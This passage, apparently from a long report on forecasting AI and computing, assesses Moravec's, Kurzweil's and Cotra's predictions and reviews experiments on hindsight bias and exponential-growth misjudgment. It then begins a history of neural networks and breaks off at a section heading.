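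| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion for $1,000 by 2030 | Microsoft's Xbox Series X, 2020: 12 trillion for $499 | About ten years early |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion for $1,000 in the 2020s | NVIDIA's RTX 4090, 2022: 83 trillion for about $870 in 1998 dollars | About right |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 20,000 trillion for $1,000 in 2023 | The same RTX 4090: 83 trillion for about $950 in 2001 dollars | About 230 times too slow |

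Yudkowsky says that computers reached Moravec's first target in 2008, but he gives no source, and System X had done it in 2003.

The comparisons favour Moravec in some ways. These machines reach their speeds by doing many floating-point calculations at once, while he was thinking of a general-purpose computer running any program. The RTX 4090 is a graphics card and needs a computer around it. He also expected a brain-like machine to need a megabyte of memory for every million instructions a second, a ratio he said had held throughout the history of computing. By that rule, the machine he forecast in 1998 would have 100 million megabytes. The RTX 4090 has about 24,000, or one four-thousandth as much. Still, it is impressive that his forecasts of speed per dollar, made 20 to 40 years ahead, were right or too cautious.

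Kurzweil projected much faster growth. He expected a $1,000 computer to match a human brain in 2023 and to have ten billion times its power in 2049, which means doubling about every nine months. The GPU series that cover several years show growth of roughly 21% to 50% a year. At those rates, computers would reach his 2023 target between about 2036 and 2051. Counting 8-bit calculations instead of 32-bit ones would reduce the shortfall from 230-fold to about 30-fold.

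Both men drew their curves when hardware was improving unusually fast. Moravec thought performance was doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s, and he saw hints in his graph of even faster doubling to come. AI Impacts later found that the price of computation had fallen tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, but only every 10 to 16 years between 2011 and 2017. A machine that is 100,000 times too expensive becomes affordable in 20 years at the old rate and in 50 to 80 years at the newer one. The date of the slowdown depends on the data, however. AI Impacts also describes a series, begun with Moravec's own figures, in which computation per dollar was still growing by 77% a year from 2000 to 2014.

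The claim about AI is harder to judge, partly because people disagree about what Moravec predicted. In his book, 2010 is the date for a supercomputer with enough power, but Yudkowsky's dialogue has an imaginary Moravec forecast "strong AI" for about that year. A section of the book discusses human equivalence within 40 years, or by about 2028, and readers still disagree about whether that means intelligent machines or only the cheap hardware to run them.

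Machines that met his 1988 estimate of the computing power needed existed from 2003, but nobody had human-level AI in 2010. Forecasts for later dates cannot be judged yet. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says Kurzweil predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do most of what a human mind can, for the late 2020s. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six leading models on real tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

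*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by Scott Alexander of *Astral Codex Ten*, suggests that Moravec failed because he didn't know that training a modern AI model takes far more computation than running it. That criticism may be fair to his 1988 book, but his 1998 essay anticipated the difference. It describes large computers "at the factory", perhaps with 1,000 times a robot's power, that would learn from large amounts of data and then copy the results into many cheap machines.

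He was wrong about the economics. He thought AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when there were already millions of people. Developers have instead spent billions of dollars on AI, because a trained model can be copied, as he himself suggested, to serve millions of customers.

### Scoring many forecasts at once

Individual forecasts become famous because they were very accurate or very inaccurate, so it is fairer to check every item on a list of forecasts written in advance.

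In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright had a panel judge the list after the period ended, and published the results in 2002. The panel considered fewer than half of the forecasts both correct and on time. The share was about 80% in computing and communications and under half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the cost and capability of computers and communications, which let a forecaster safely assume that whatever was too expensive in 1967 would become affordable.

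Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) studied forecasts that several authors made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment armies would have by about 2020. They asked technical experts to rate how far each forecast had come true, and called the overall accuracy "quite high". Forecasts about collecting and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new weapons or armour.

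Two independent evaluations of forecasts made 20 to 33 years ahead found that computing is easier to forecast than most technology. But both periods include years between 1985 and 2006, when computation per dollar grew fastest. A forecaster who assumed that computers would get much better would have done well in either period, but would do less well if the slower growth since 2005 continues.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on forecasting AI, reviewed this literature in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He concluded that nobody really knows how well people can forecast more than ten years ahead. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether they were overconfident. There is also usually no simple forecasting rule to compare them with, so a success rate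 of 80% could reflect skill or just easy questions.

The judges also know how things turned out. A phrase that could have meant several things in 1967 may look like a clear description of a mobile phone to someone who owns one. Albright, Kott and Perconti all used judges looking back from near the end of the period, and no rating scale can completely remove the effect of hindsight.

### How Cotra's 2020 forecast worked

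Cotra's report avoids several of these weaknesses. She gave probabilities and wrote down the number she assumed for each input, so readers can see which were wrong. She forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Like Moravec, Cotra started with an estimate of the brain's computation, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She assumed an AI system would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs are often less efficient than biological ones. She then estimated in six ways how much computation training such a system would take with 2020 methods. The table uses the round figures from *Biological Anchors*.

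| Basis for the estimate | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain computes while a child grows up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| The same network with feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| The same network with feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome holds | 10³³ | 10% |
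| Everything that animal brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% allowed for the possibility that none of these was right. The evolutionary estimate multiplies about 10¹⁶ seconds of animal life by 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ FLOP/s for each. Its typical animal is a nematode worm, because larger animals are too few to affect the total much.

A simplified calculation shows how these estimates become dates. The most heavily weighted estimate is 10³³ FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training run would have cost about $10¹⁶, or ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed three trends.

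1. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
2. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. The calculation uses 2.5.
3. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and developers' spending on such a run then doubles every two years.

Let *t* be the number of years after 2020. Affordable spending, 10⁹ × 2^((*t* − 5)/2) dollars, must equal the falling cost, 10¹⁶ ÷ (2^(*t*/2.5) × 2^(*t*/2.5)) dollars. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives *t* × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 25.75, so *t* is 19.8 and the date is about 2040. Cotra's median came later, partly because Cotra put about a third of the weight on harder estimates or on none of the estimates.

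In the same equation, if the price halves only every 4.1 years, as the superforecasters' answers implied, the date moves from 2040 to about 2043. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, it moves to 2030. Hardware matters less here than in a calculation that holds everything else fixed, because higher spending and better algorithms can make up for slow growth in price-performance.

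### How Cotra's inputs turned out

Cotra's hardware projection has been close so far. She projected that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. Renting an H100 GPU that year cost about $2 to $3 an hour. If the GPU runs at a third of its peak speed, as Cotra assumed for AI chips, a dollar buys 4 to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Her spending forecast sounded extreme in 2020, when the most expensive training run had cost a few million dollars. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her $1 billion with the superforecasters' median of $35 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, had cost more than $100 million. Her forecast, which extended a trend, came much closer on this question than the superforecasters' did.

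In 2025 John Crox compared forecasts like Cotra's with Epoch AI's newer estimates. The figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which Alexander published in 2026, are for effective computation: the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra's assumptions made this grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch's estimates, it grew 10.7-fold, because computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. (The 3.6 in Cotra's total and the 3.6 in Epoch's growth of computation alone are a coincidence.)

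Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year. Dividing her total of 3.6-fold annual growth in effective computation by 1.3 leaves about 2.8-fold growth in computation itself, compared with Epoch's 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, her underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of her error. Over five years, growth of 10.7-fold a year gives about 230 times as much effective computation as her total rate. A forecaster using Cotra's rates would have expected the amount available after five years to arrive about four years later than it did.

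Calling the hardware and spending forecasts "roughly right" is slightly generous. Epoch measured fivefold yearly growth in training computation, which is faster than the 3.6-fold growth in Crox's comparison. That comparison also draws on companies' plans for the next few years. Compared only with past data, Cotra's spending forecast was too low as well.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation each of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the best-known model of 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise something nobody has built. She therefore lengthened the halving time to two to three years.

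Without that adjustment, her rate would have been about 68% a year. This is much better than 30% but still far below Epoch's estimate of 200%, so caution explains only about a third of the error in this input. The rest came from the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress in algorithms can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task. The figure of 3.0 is also less certain than a price, because it depends on which tasks researchers choose to measure.

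Cotra called her estimate of algorithmic progress her weakest input, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on the other three. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model in 2022 for treating such rates as single numbers. Using a range for algorithmic progress would have widened her overall forecast and raised the chance of early dates.

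### Whether hardware trends can date AI at all

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that correcting the inputs would not make this kind of forecast reliable. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. He argued that only the first has a trend to graph, and that forecasters study hardware in detail because it is easier to measure, even though it cannot determine the date alone.

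Yudkowsky compared forecasting AGI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Machines and brains use energy in completely different ways, and he expected the same to be true of computation.

Cotra could answer that her model already allowed for better algorithms. Yudkowsky replied by testing that allowance against past progress. If algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, they became only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should then be able to reproduce any 2021 AI system with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation. He thought this was obviously false, because in 2006 nobody knew how to get better results from a much larger neural network.

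Chess programs provide some evidence that hardware contributed more to progress and some that software did. Paul Christiano, who worked with Cotra on *Biological Anchors*, used test games to compare Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with the much newer Stockfish 8. According to *Biological Anchors*, modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation Fritz used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computation well over a thousandfold, so hardware contributed much more on that measure. But software contributed far more to playing as well as the programs of 2015, because Fritz could not reach that level with any practical amount of computation.

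Mark Xu, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, suggested a way to reconcile the two results. Each algorithm improves with more computation up to some level and then gains very little. A new algorithm may be only slightly better than the old one at that level, but it keeps improving beyond it. If researchers always find the next algorithm soon after they have enough computation to use it, hardware will determine the pace of progress even though the new ideas are essential, but the argument depends heavily on that assumption.

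Carl Shulman, who had defended the focus on hardware, thought Yudkowsky was also unfair to Moravec. Shulman accepted that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts, and that the end of Dennard scaling had surprised Moravec and Kurzweil along with most of the industry. Even so, he wrote, an AI boom that used huge amounts of computation had begun when machines were in roughly the range of power Moravec had proposed, which was far from obvious in 1988. This is a good defence of Moravec's view that computation matters, but machines take decades to cross that range, so it gives only a very rough date.

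Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt that every AI forecast puts strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Forecasters who start with a sense that 30 years sounds reasonable may adjust uncertain inputs, without noticing, until the model gives a similar answer.

The evidence for Platt's law is mixed. Yudkowsky's examples include Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who in 1993 predicted superhuman intelligence within 30 years, but Vinge knew about the law and may have been joking. Moravec's forecast of 2010 and Kurzweil's of 2023 were each 22 years ahead, and both dates were for hardware. When Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past AI forecasts, the line didn't match the law well. After he removed every prediction later than 2100, an arbitrary cutoff, as he admitted, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years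 ahead. More recent forecasts have broken the pattern. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, only 18 years ahead.

Nostalgebraist's complaint that the report depended on Moore's law is easier to test, because the model can be run without that assumption. If computation never became cheaper than it was in 2020, the model would still give a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. An 860-fold improvement raises that to 52%, and the roughly ten million-fold improvement that Cotra allowed for raises it to 78%. Each factor of ten adds about six percentage points. The effect is gradual because, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out, her estimates of the computation needed cover more than 20 powers of ten.

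Moore's law matters most for the later dates. Reaching 2052 in the model requires the price of computation to halve about 11 times after 2025. Once the buyer's electricity costs are included, that is nearly as many halvings as the estimated limits of CMOS chips allow. Dates after 2052 increasingly depend on a new kind of hardware. Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to be the more important criticism.

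Alexander concluded in 2026 that Cotra had been right about nearly everything except the final forecast. AI did improve mainly through more computation, and "effective computation" proved a useful way to measure it. Yudkowsky had expected a new method to replace deep learning eventually, but none had. He had also suspected that models like GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4. They have kept improving, although developers now add other kinds of training to the original method. He was closer on the date, having argued that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning worked quickly or because researchers would find something better.

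Alexander said Cotra's conclusion was about 20 years too late, and noted that a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, gave 2030 with Crox's corrected inputs. But AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he was comparing an old forecast with newer ones, which could also change.

In 2020 Cotra had four uncertain inputs and good reasons to adjust several of them in either direction. It is easier to say in 2026 that correcting one of them would have fixed the model. Yudkowsky expected this kind of review and wrote that by 2040 somebody would claim that everything since 2020 had followed a trend, but "which trend the hindsighter will pick out is not predictable to us in advance".

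## Experiments on hindsight bias and on judging exponential growth

Yudkowsky's remark about "the hindsighter" refers to hindsight bias, which psychologists have measured since the 1970s. In separate experiments, people asked to continue an exponential series badly underestimated how far it would climb, an error that would make hardware forecasts too low. The experiments below concerned wars, diplomatic visits, laboratory rats and pollution figures, not chips, so applying them to a hardware forecast is an inference, and some of its steps are weaker than others.

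### A war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the founding 1975 paper on hindsight bias, describes an experiment using events that readers could reason about without knowing the outcome. One was the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students read a 150-word account in which a small force of brave fighters on home ground faced British commanders who were used to wars on the plains. One group gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, a different outcome for each group, so three of the four groups read a false ending.

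All five groups estimated how likely each outcome was in light of the passage. The table gives the averages for one set of 100 students.

| Outcome | Readers who did not know the ending | Readers who believed this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

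The first column of percentages adds up to about 100%, as it should, but the second adds up to 171% because each group thought the same 150 words pointed towards the ending it had been given.

Fischhoff repeated the test with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases, using about 370 students in all. Students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it, which would raise a probability of 30% to 46%. The odds rose by a larger factor for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Only 2.1% of the students who were told an outcome gave it a probability of 100%, so Fischhoff named the effect "creeping determinism" to distinguish it from a belief that everything has to happen as it does.

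The ending also changed which facts readers thought important. In one group, Hebrew-speaking readers rated on a seven-point scale how much it mattered that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.8, those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1, and those who didn't know the ending gave it 4.3.

Some of this could be sensible. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two reds and two blues. The fifth ball is blue. Before the fifth draw, the chance of blue was 50%. Afterwards, it is right to revise that estimate upwards, to 4/7 (57%) if every mixture was equally plausible at the start. In the same way, a reader can learn something about colonial wars from how one ended.

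Fischhoff's next experiment ruled out this defence. He gave 80 students the accounts with endings and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Learning from the outcome could not justify any increase here, but the probability they gave to the reported outcome still rose by 9.2 points on average. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered, and the probability rose by 8.7 points. These instructions therefore reduced the effect by at most a fifth, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

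The Gurkha war, the example later writers usually retell, gave the weakest evidence of hindsight bias in the second experiment. Readers rated two of its four outcomes as slightly less probable when they believed those outcomes had happened. Fischhoff saw no explanation except sampling error.

### Forecasts that people remembered wrongly

Fischhoff and Beyth used President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union to study people who had made forecasts and then lived through the results, which was more realistic than having them read about a forgotten war. Before each trip, the researchers asked Israeli students for the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the two superpowers agreeing to a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to reproduce the probabilities they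 had given, and then to mark which events they thought had happened.

About three quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened. This shift appeared in 67% of students after two weeks and in 84% after several months, but the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical answers. For an event that a student had given a 20% chance, the lines put the remembered figure at about 61% if the student believed the event had happened and about 20% if the student believed it had not. Ordinary forgetting might pull all the answers towards the middle, but it would not separate them according to what happened later.

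The distortion was much weaker for events that did not occur. Only 57% of students remembered giving those events a lower probability than they had, and in one introductory psychology class about 60% remembered giving them a higher one. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest one reason specific to Nixon's trips. Before he left, he might have cancelled, in which case none of the outcomes could have happened. Once he had gone, the students may have forgotten that doubt and so remembered rating every outcome as more likely than they had.

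Faulty memory makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. Their remembered forecasts contained almost no such cases. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50%. This person might decide to prepare better for 50% events, and would then be unprepared again when the next event rated at 30% happened. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence reports that the finding matches the experience of professional analysts, who rarely seem very surprised by the events they follow.

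### Guessing whether a result will repeat

In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff published the experiment closest to judging a research programme. Students read about scientific studies, including one in which researchers injected a virgin rat with blood from a rat that had just given birth, to see whether she would start caring for the pups. The hindsight group learned what the first rat had done, then estimated how many of ten more rats would do the same. The foresight group heard that the study had not yet taken place, and made the same estimate for each possible first result.

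Both groups therefore reasoned from the same evidence, one rat's behavior. The only difference was whether the rat was real or hypothetical. The students who believed the result was real found it less surprising and expected it to repeat more reliably.

The design matters for forecasting because these students were predicting something that had not happened yet. Participants in Fischhoff's war study and the Nixon study misjudged the past, but a forecaster might make that mistake and still predict well. Slovic and Fischhoff found that hindsight bias also distorts expectations about new observations. The foresight students had just considered both possible results, so they could still imagine the study going the other way.

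FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one replication, with 608 participants, of the first of these experiments and classes it as successful.

### How large the effect is

Psychologists usually express such differences as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. This is easier to picture as the chance that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. With no bias, that chance would be 50%.

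Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham combined 122 studies in 1991 and reported a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. They called the effect small, and it was smaller still for people familiar with the task. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found an average *d* of 0.39.

The newer replications got different results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore an outcome they already know, and found a clear effect with 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians under a preregistered plan and found no significant difference between the groups. Pooling all the comparisons afterwards gave a *d* of only 0.12.

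| Evidence | Number | *d* | How often the person who knows gives the higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 122 studies | 0.35 | 60% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | 95 studies | 0.39 | 61% |
| Chen and colleagues, past events | 890 people | 0.60 | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues, whether a result will repeat | 608 people | 0.40 | 61% |
| Seda and colleagues, past events | 431 people | 0.12 | 53% |

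The percentages rest on the assumption that answers follow a bell curve. Seda and colleagues report a pooled figure of 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.37. The interval is oddly lopsided, so one of the three numbers may be a misprint.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff and two failed ones. The two failures may well be a thesis and a later paper about the same participants, since their results are nearly identical and both looked for a link with depressive symptoms. Counting them once and weighting the Brazilian study and the larger study by sample size gives a *d* of about 0.44, close to the average from the older literature. This estimate is crude, and it doesn't explain why the two studies differ so much. Still, a modest effect fits the evidence better than a powerful bias or none.

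### Three separate effects

Hartmut Blank, Steffen Nestler and colleagues argued in 2008 that hindsight bias has three components: misremembering what one predicted, coming to think the outcome was inevitable, and coming to think it was foreseeable. In studies of elections, the components differed in size and sometimes in direction, and distorted memory was essentially uncorrelated with a feeling of foreseeability. Someone can remember a forecast accurately and still feel that the result had to happen.

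For hardware, distorted memory is the easiest component of hindsight bias to correct, because the important forecasts, including Moore's, are in print. The feeling that Moore's law was inevitable is harder to correct, because no document records how likely the trend was to fail. The feeling that it was foreseeable can lead a historian to wrongly blame the engineers who warned in the 1970s that chips would stop shrinking for not knowing better.

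Fischhoff thought the best explanation was that people immediately absorb an outcome into everything else they know about the event. As they make sense of the whole story, they give more weight to facts that fit the outcome. They do this so easily that they don't notice it, which would explain why instructions to ignore the outcome fail. He considered two other mechanisms. Reasoning backwards from the outcome may hide the points where events could have gone differently, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turnings near the entrance. Or people may start from a probability of 100%, because the event happened, and adjust downwards too little.

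Ulrich Hoffrage, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer offered a more favourable account of hindsight bias in 2000, describing it as a by-product of learning. People update what they know when they get new information, and when they later try to reconstruct an old judgment, they can only use the updated knowledge. Keeping every outdated belief would be of little use in daily life, but a forecaster who wants to know how uncertain an outcome looked beforehand needs those beliefs and has to get them from documents written at the time.

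Reading documents written afterwards may not correct hindsight bias, since written work such as Wikipedia articles can also contain it (Meuer and Oeberst, 2022). People who learn the history of computing from such accounts may pick up the writers' bias, even if they never made a forecast that they could misremember.

### What reduces it

In Fischhoff's experiments, telling people to disregard the outcome hardly reduced their hindsight bias. In 1977 he also described the bias to people and urged them to avoid it, but that didn't work either. His retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), says that warnings have little effect, but that restructuring how people think about past events might help.

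Making a forecast beforehand also doesn't protect people from hindsight bias if they later rely on memory. Fischhoff and Beyth asked some students only after Nixon's trips what they would have predicted. Between 60% and 66% of them generally showed the bias, about the same as among the students who had written down predictions before the trips.

The most useful remedy is to argue for an outcome that didn't happen. Slovic and Fischhoff asked some of their hindsight students how they would have explained the opposite result, which narrowed the gap between the groups but didn't close it. Hal Arkes and colleagues tested a similar technique in 1988 on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a patient's case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned the correct diagnosis and then estimated the probability they would have given it. Fewer showed hindsight bias if they first had to write down one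 reason for each diagnosis.

Listing more alternative outcomes can make hindsight bias worse. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker used the Gurkha war again, asking people to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. People found it hard to think of ten and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. They saw the known outcome as more inevitable than did those who listed two.

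For Moore's law, this suggests describing in detail one or two ways the trend could have ended by 1990, such as an unsolved leakage problem or too few customers to pay for the next factory. Nobody in these experiments tried this on a technology, but it takes very little effort.

### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a short series of numbers and asked them to continue it by intuition. One series was an imaginary pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in consecutive years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years after the last value the index would reach about 22,000.

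Most answers were far lower. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Answers this low can come from adding 93, the last step in the pollution series, in each of the next five years, which gives only 613, less than 3% of the correct value. Even people who expect the growth to speed up can fall well short. Assuming growth of 70% a year instead of the true 172% gives about 2,100.

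The error increased with the growth rate. Participants did no better when Wagenaar and Sagaria explained exponential growth to them beforehand, or when they worked with growing quantities every day. Graphs didn't correct the error either. In 1978 Wagenaar and Han Timmers found that giving people more data points did not improve their extrapolations, which suggests that a longer record of chips may not correct a reader's intuition.

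Later research found the same mistake outside the laboratory. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2009 that American households that underestimated compound interest tended to borrow more and save less. In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans judged the spread of the coronavirus as if it grew by a constant amount. Unlike Wagenaar and Sagaria, they improved people's estimates by explaining the error to them. The two results may differ because the later participants had a specific, very public example to consider.

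The same habit would make a 30-year hardware projection far too low. Someone who intuitively accounts for only half of the 15 doublings at Moore's rate would expect growth by a factor of about 180 instead of 33,000. The half is only an illustration, but Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants often did worse over a much shorter series.

### From the laboratory to a hardware forecast

A random-walk projection takes its drift and volatility straight from the data, so they are the same whether the forecaster thinks the trend was inevitable or lucky. Hindsight bias can distort the projection only through the forecaster's judgment, either in choosing which series to project or in deciding how likely the rate is to change for reasons that the formula leaves out.

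We can check the size of the effect on the second of these decisions. Suppose an unbiased forecaster would see a 50% chance that a trend slows permanently in the next 30 years. If hindsight doubled the odds of continued growth, as being told an outcome doubled its odds in Fischhoff's first experiment, the forecaster would put the chance of a slowdown at 33%. That is a real error, but a slowdown would still be a prominent part of the forecast. The consequences are more serious when the unbiased chance is low. A 5% chance would become 2.6%, just above the 2.5% that a 95% range leaves out at each end.

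By this measure, hindsight bias is a smaller problem in hardware forecasting than several others. Choosing between the growth rates of GPU price-performance before and after 2015 changes a 30-year projection far more than shifting one probability from 50% to 33%. The modest effects in the meta-analyses support the same conclusion.

The bias may be larger outside the laboratory, however, for two reasons. The students in these experiments had known the outcome for minutes or months, while people who work with computers have lived with Moore's law for decades, and the Nixon study suggests that the bias grows with time. A forecaster also makes many judgments about the past. If each one makes the past seem slightly more inevitable than it was, the errors may add up, although no experiment described here measured that. On the other hand, chip engineers know their subject far better than the students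 knew Nepal, and familiarity reduced the effect in the 1991 meta-analysis.

Slovic and Fischhoff's rat experiment only partly supports the claim that hindsight bias distorts projections of hardware progress. Their students predicted the results of repeating the same study under the same conditions, but chip makers have to produce the next 15 doublings with transistors much closer to the size of atoms. A forecaster therefore has to ask both whether past success was luck and whether the conditions behind it still hold. The experiment more closely matches the question of whether a research result, such as the success of neural networks, was bound to come out as it did.

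Exponential growth bias is a simpler case, because doing the arithmetic removes it. Moore, Kurzweil and Cotra all did the arithmetic, using logarithmic scales or formulas. Readers of their forecasts, and forecasters who rely partly on intuition, may still dismiss a correct result because it feels absurdly large. The superforecasters' estimate for the cost of the most expensive training run turned out to be far too low. This bias could explain the error, but so could ordinary caution about a new and fast-rising expense, and the forecast alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

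The two biases mostly affect different parts of a forecast, so they generally do not cancel out. Underestimating exponential growth lowers the central figure, while hindsight bias mainly narrows the range around it by making people too sure that growth will continue. Someone with both biases can be confident that the trend will last and still guess a final value a hundred times too low.

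## How neural networks went from a minority method to the standard one

Nearly every leading AI system today is a neural network. Documents from the time support the popular history of how this happened only for some years and some groups of researchers. In that history, a few stubborn researchers kept a despised idea alive until computers became fast enough to prove them right. Hindsight can distort this story by making the success look inevitable or the earlier neglect look more complete than it was.

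### What training a network involves

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on an output that depends on the sum. To train a network to recognise images, a computer runs a labelled picture through it, measures the error in the answer, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with millions more pictures.

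AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, needed about 1.4 billion multiplications and additions to process one picture. During training, calculating the corrections to the weights roughly tripled that. Training went through a set of 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, so it took about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is more than 300 million times the computation the trained network needed to recognise a single picture.

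### The perceptron and its critics

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the first famous learning network, the perceptron, with money from the US Navy. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the hardware version he built, which had 400 light-sensitive cells. Its weights were adjustable resistors, which electric motors turned as the machine learned.

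Publicity for the perceptron went far beyond what the machine could do. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected to take about a year to finish a perceptron that could "perceive, recognize and identify its surroundings without human training or control". According to another report that week, later perceptrons would instantly translate speech from one language to another.

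Symbolic AI was the main rival. Its researchers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols, such as the steps of a logical proof, instead of letting a machine learn from examples. In 1969, two of them, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of Rosenblatt's approach. They proved that networks with only one layer of adjustable weights could not do some simple tasks.

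The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a unit has weights *a* and *b* and outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold *c*.

1. If both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0. So *c* is at least 0.
2. If only one input is 1, the sum is *a* or *b*, and the output must be 1. So *a* and *b* are both greater than *c*, and *a* + *b* is greater than 2*c*, which is at least *c*.
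3. If both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so *a* + *b* cannot be greater than *c*. This contradicts the second step.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. But in 1969 researchers had no good general method for training the extra layer. Minsky and Papert's proof covered only one layer. Their view of networks with several layers was an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and they called checking this judgment an important research problem.

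Funding had begun to favour symbolic AI before the book appeared. Cardon and colleagues cite an estimate that a small group of mainly symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what the US Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent on AI between 1964 and 1974. Symbolic AI also ran into trouble in the early 1970s, when Stanford's robot Shakey lost its military funding and a critical report helped end public support in Britain. Neural networks therefore did badly in a decade that was lean for most of AI.

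### How researchers rewrote the dispute

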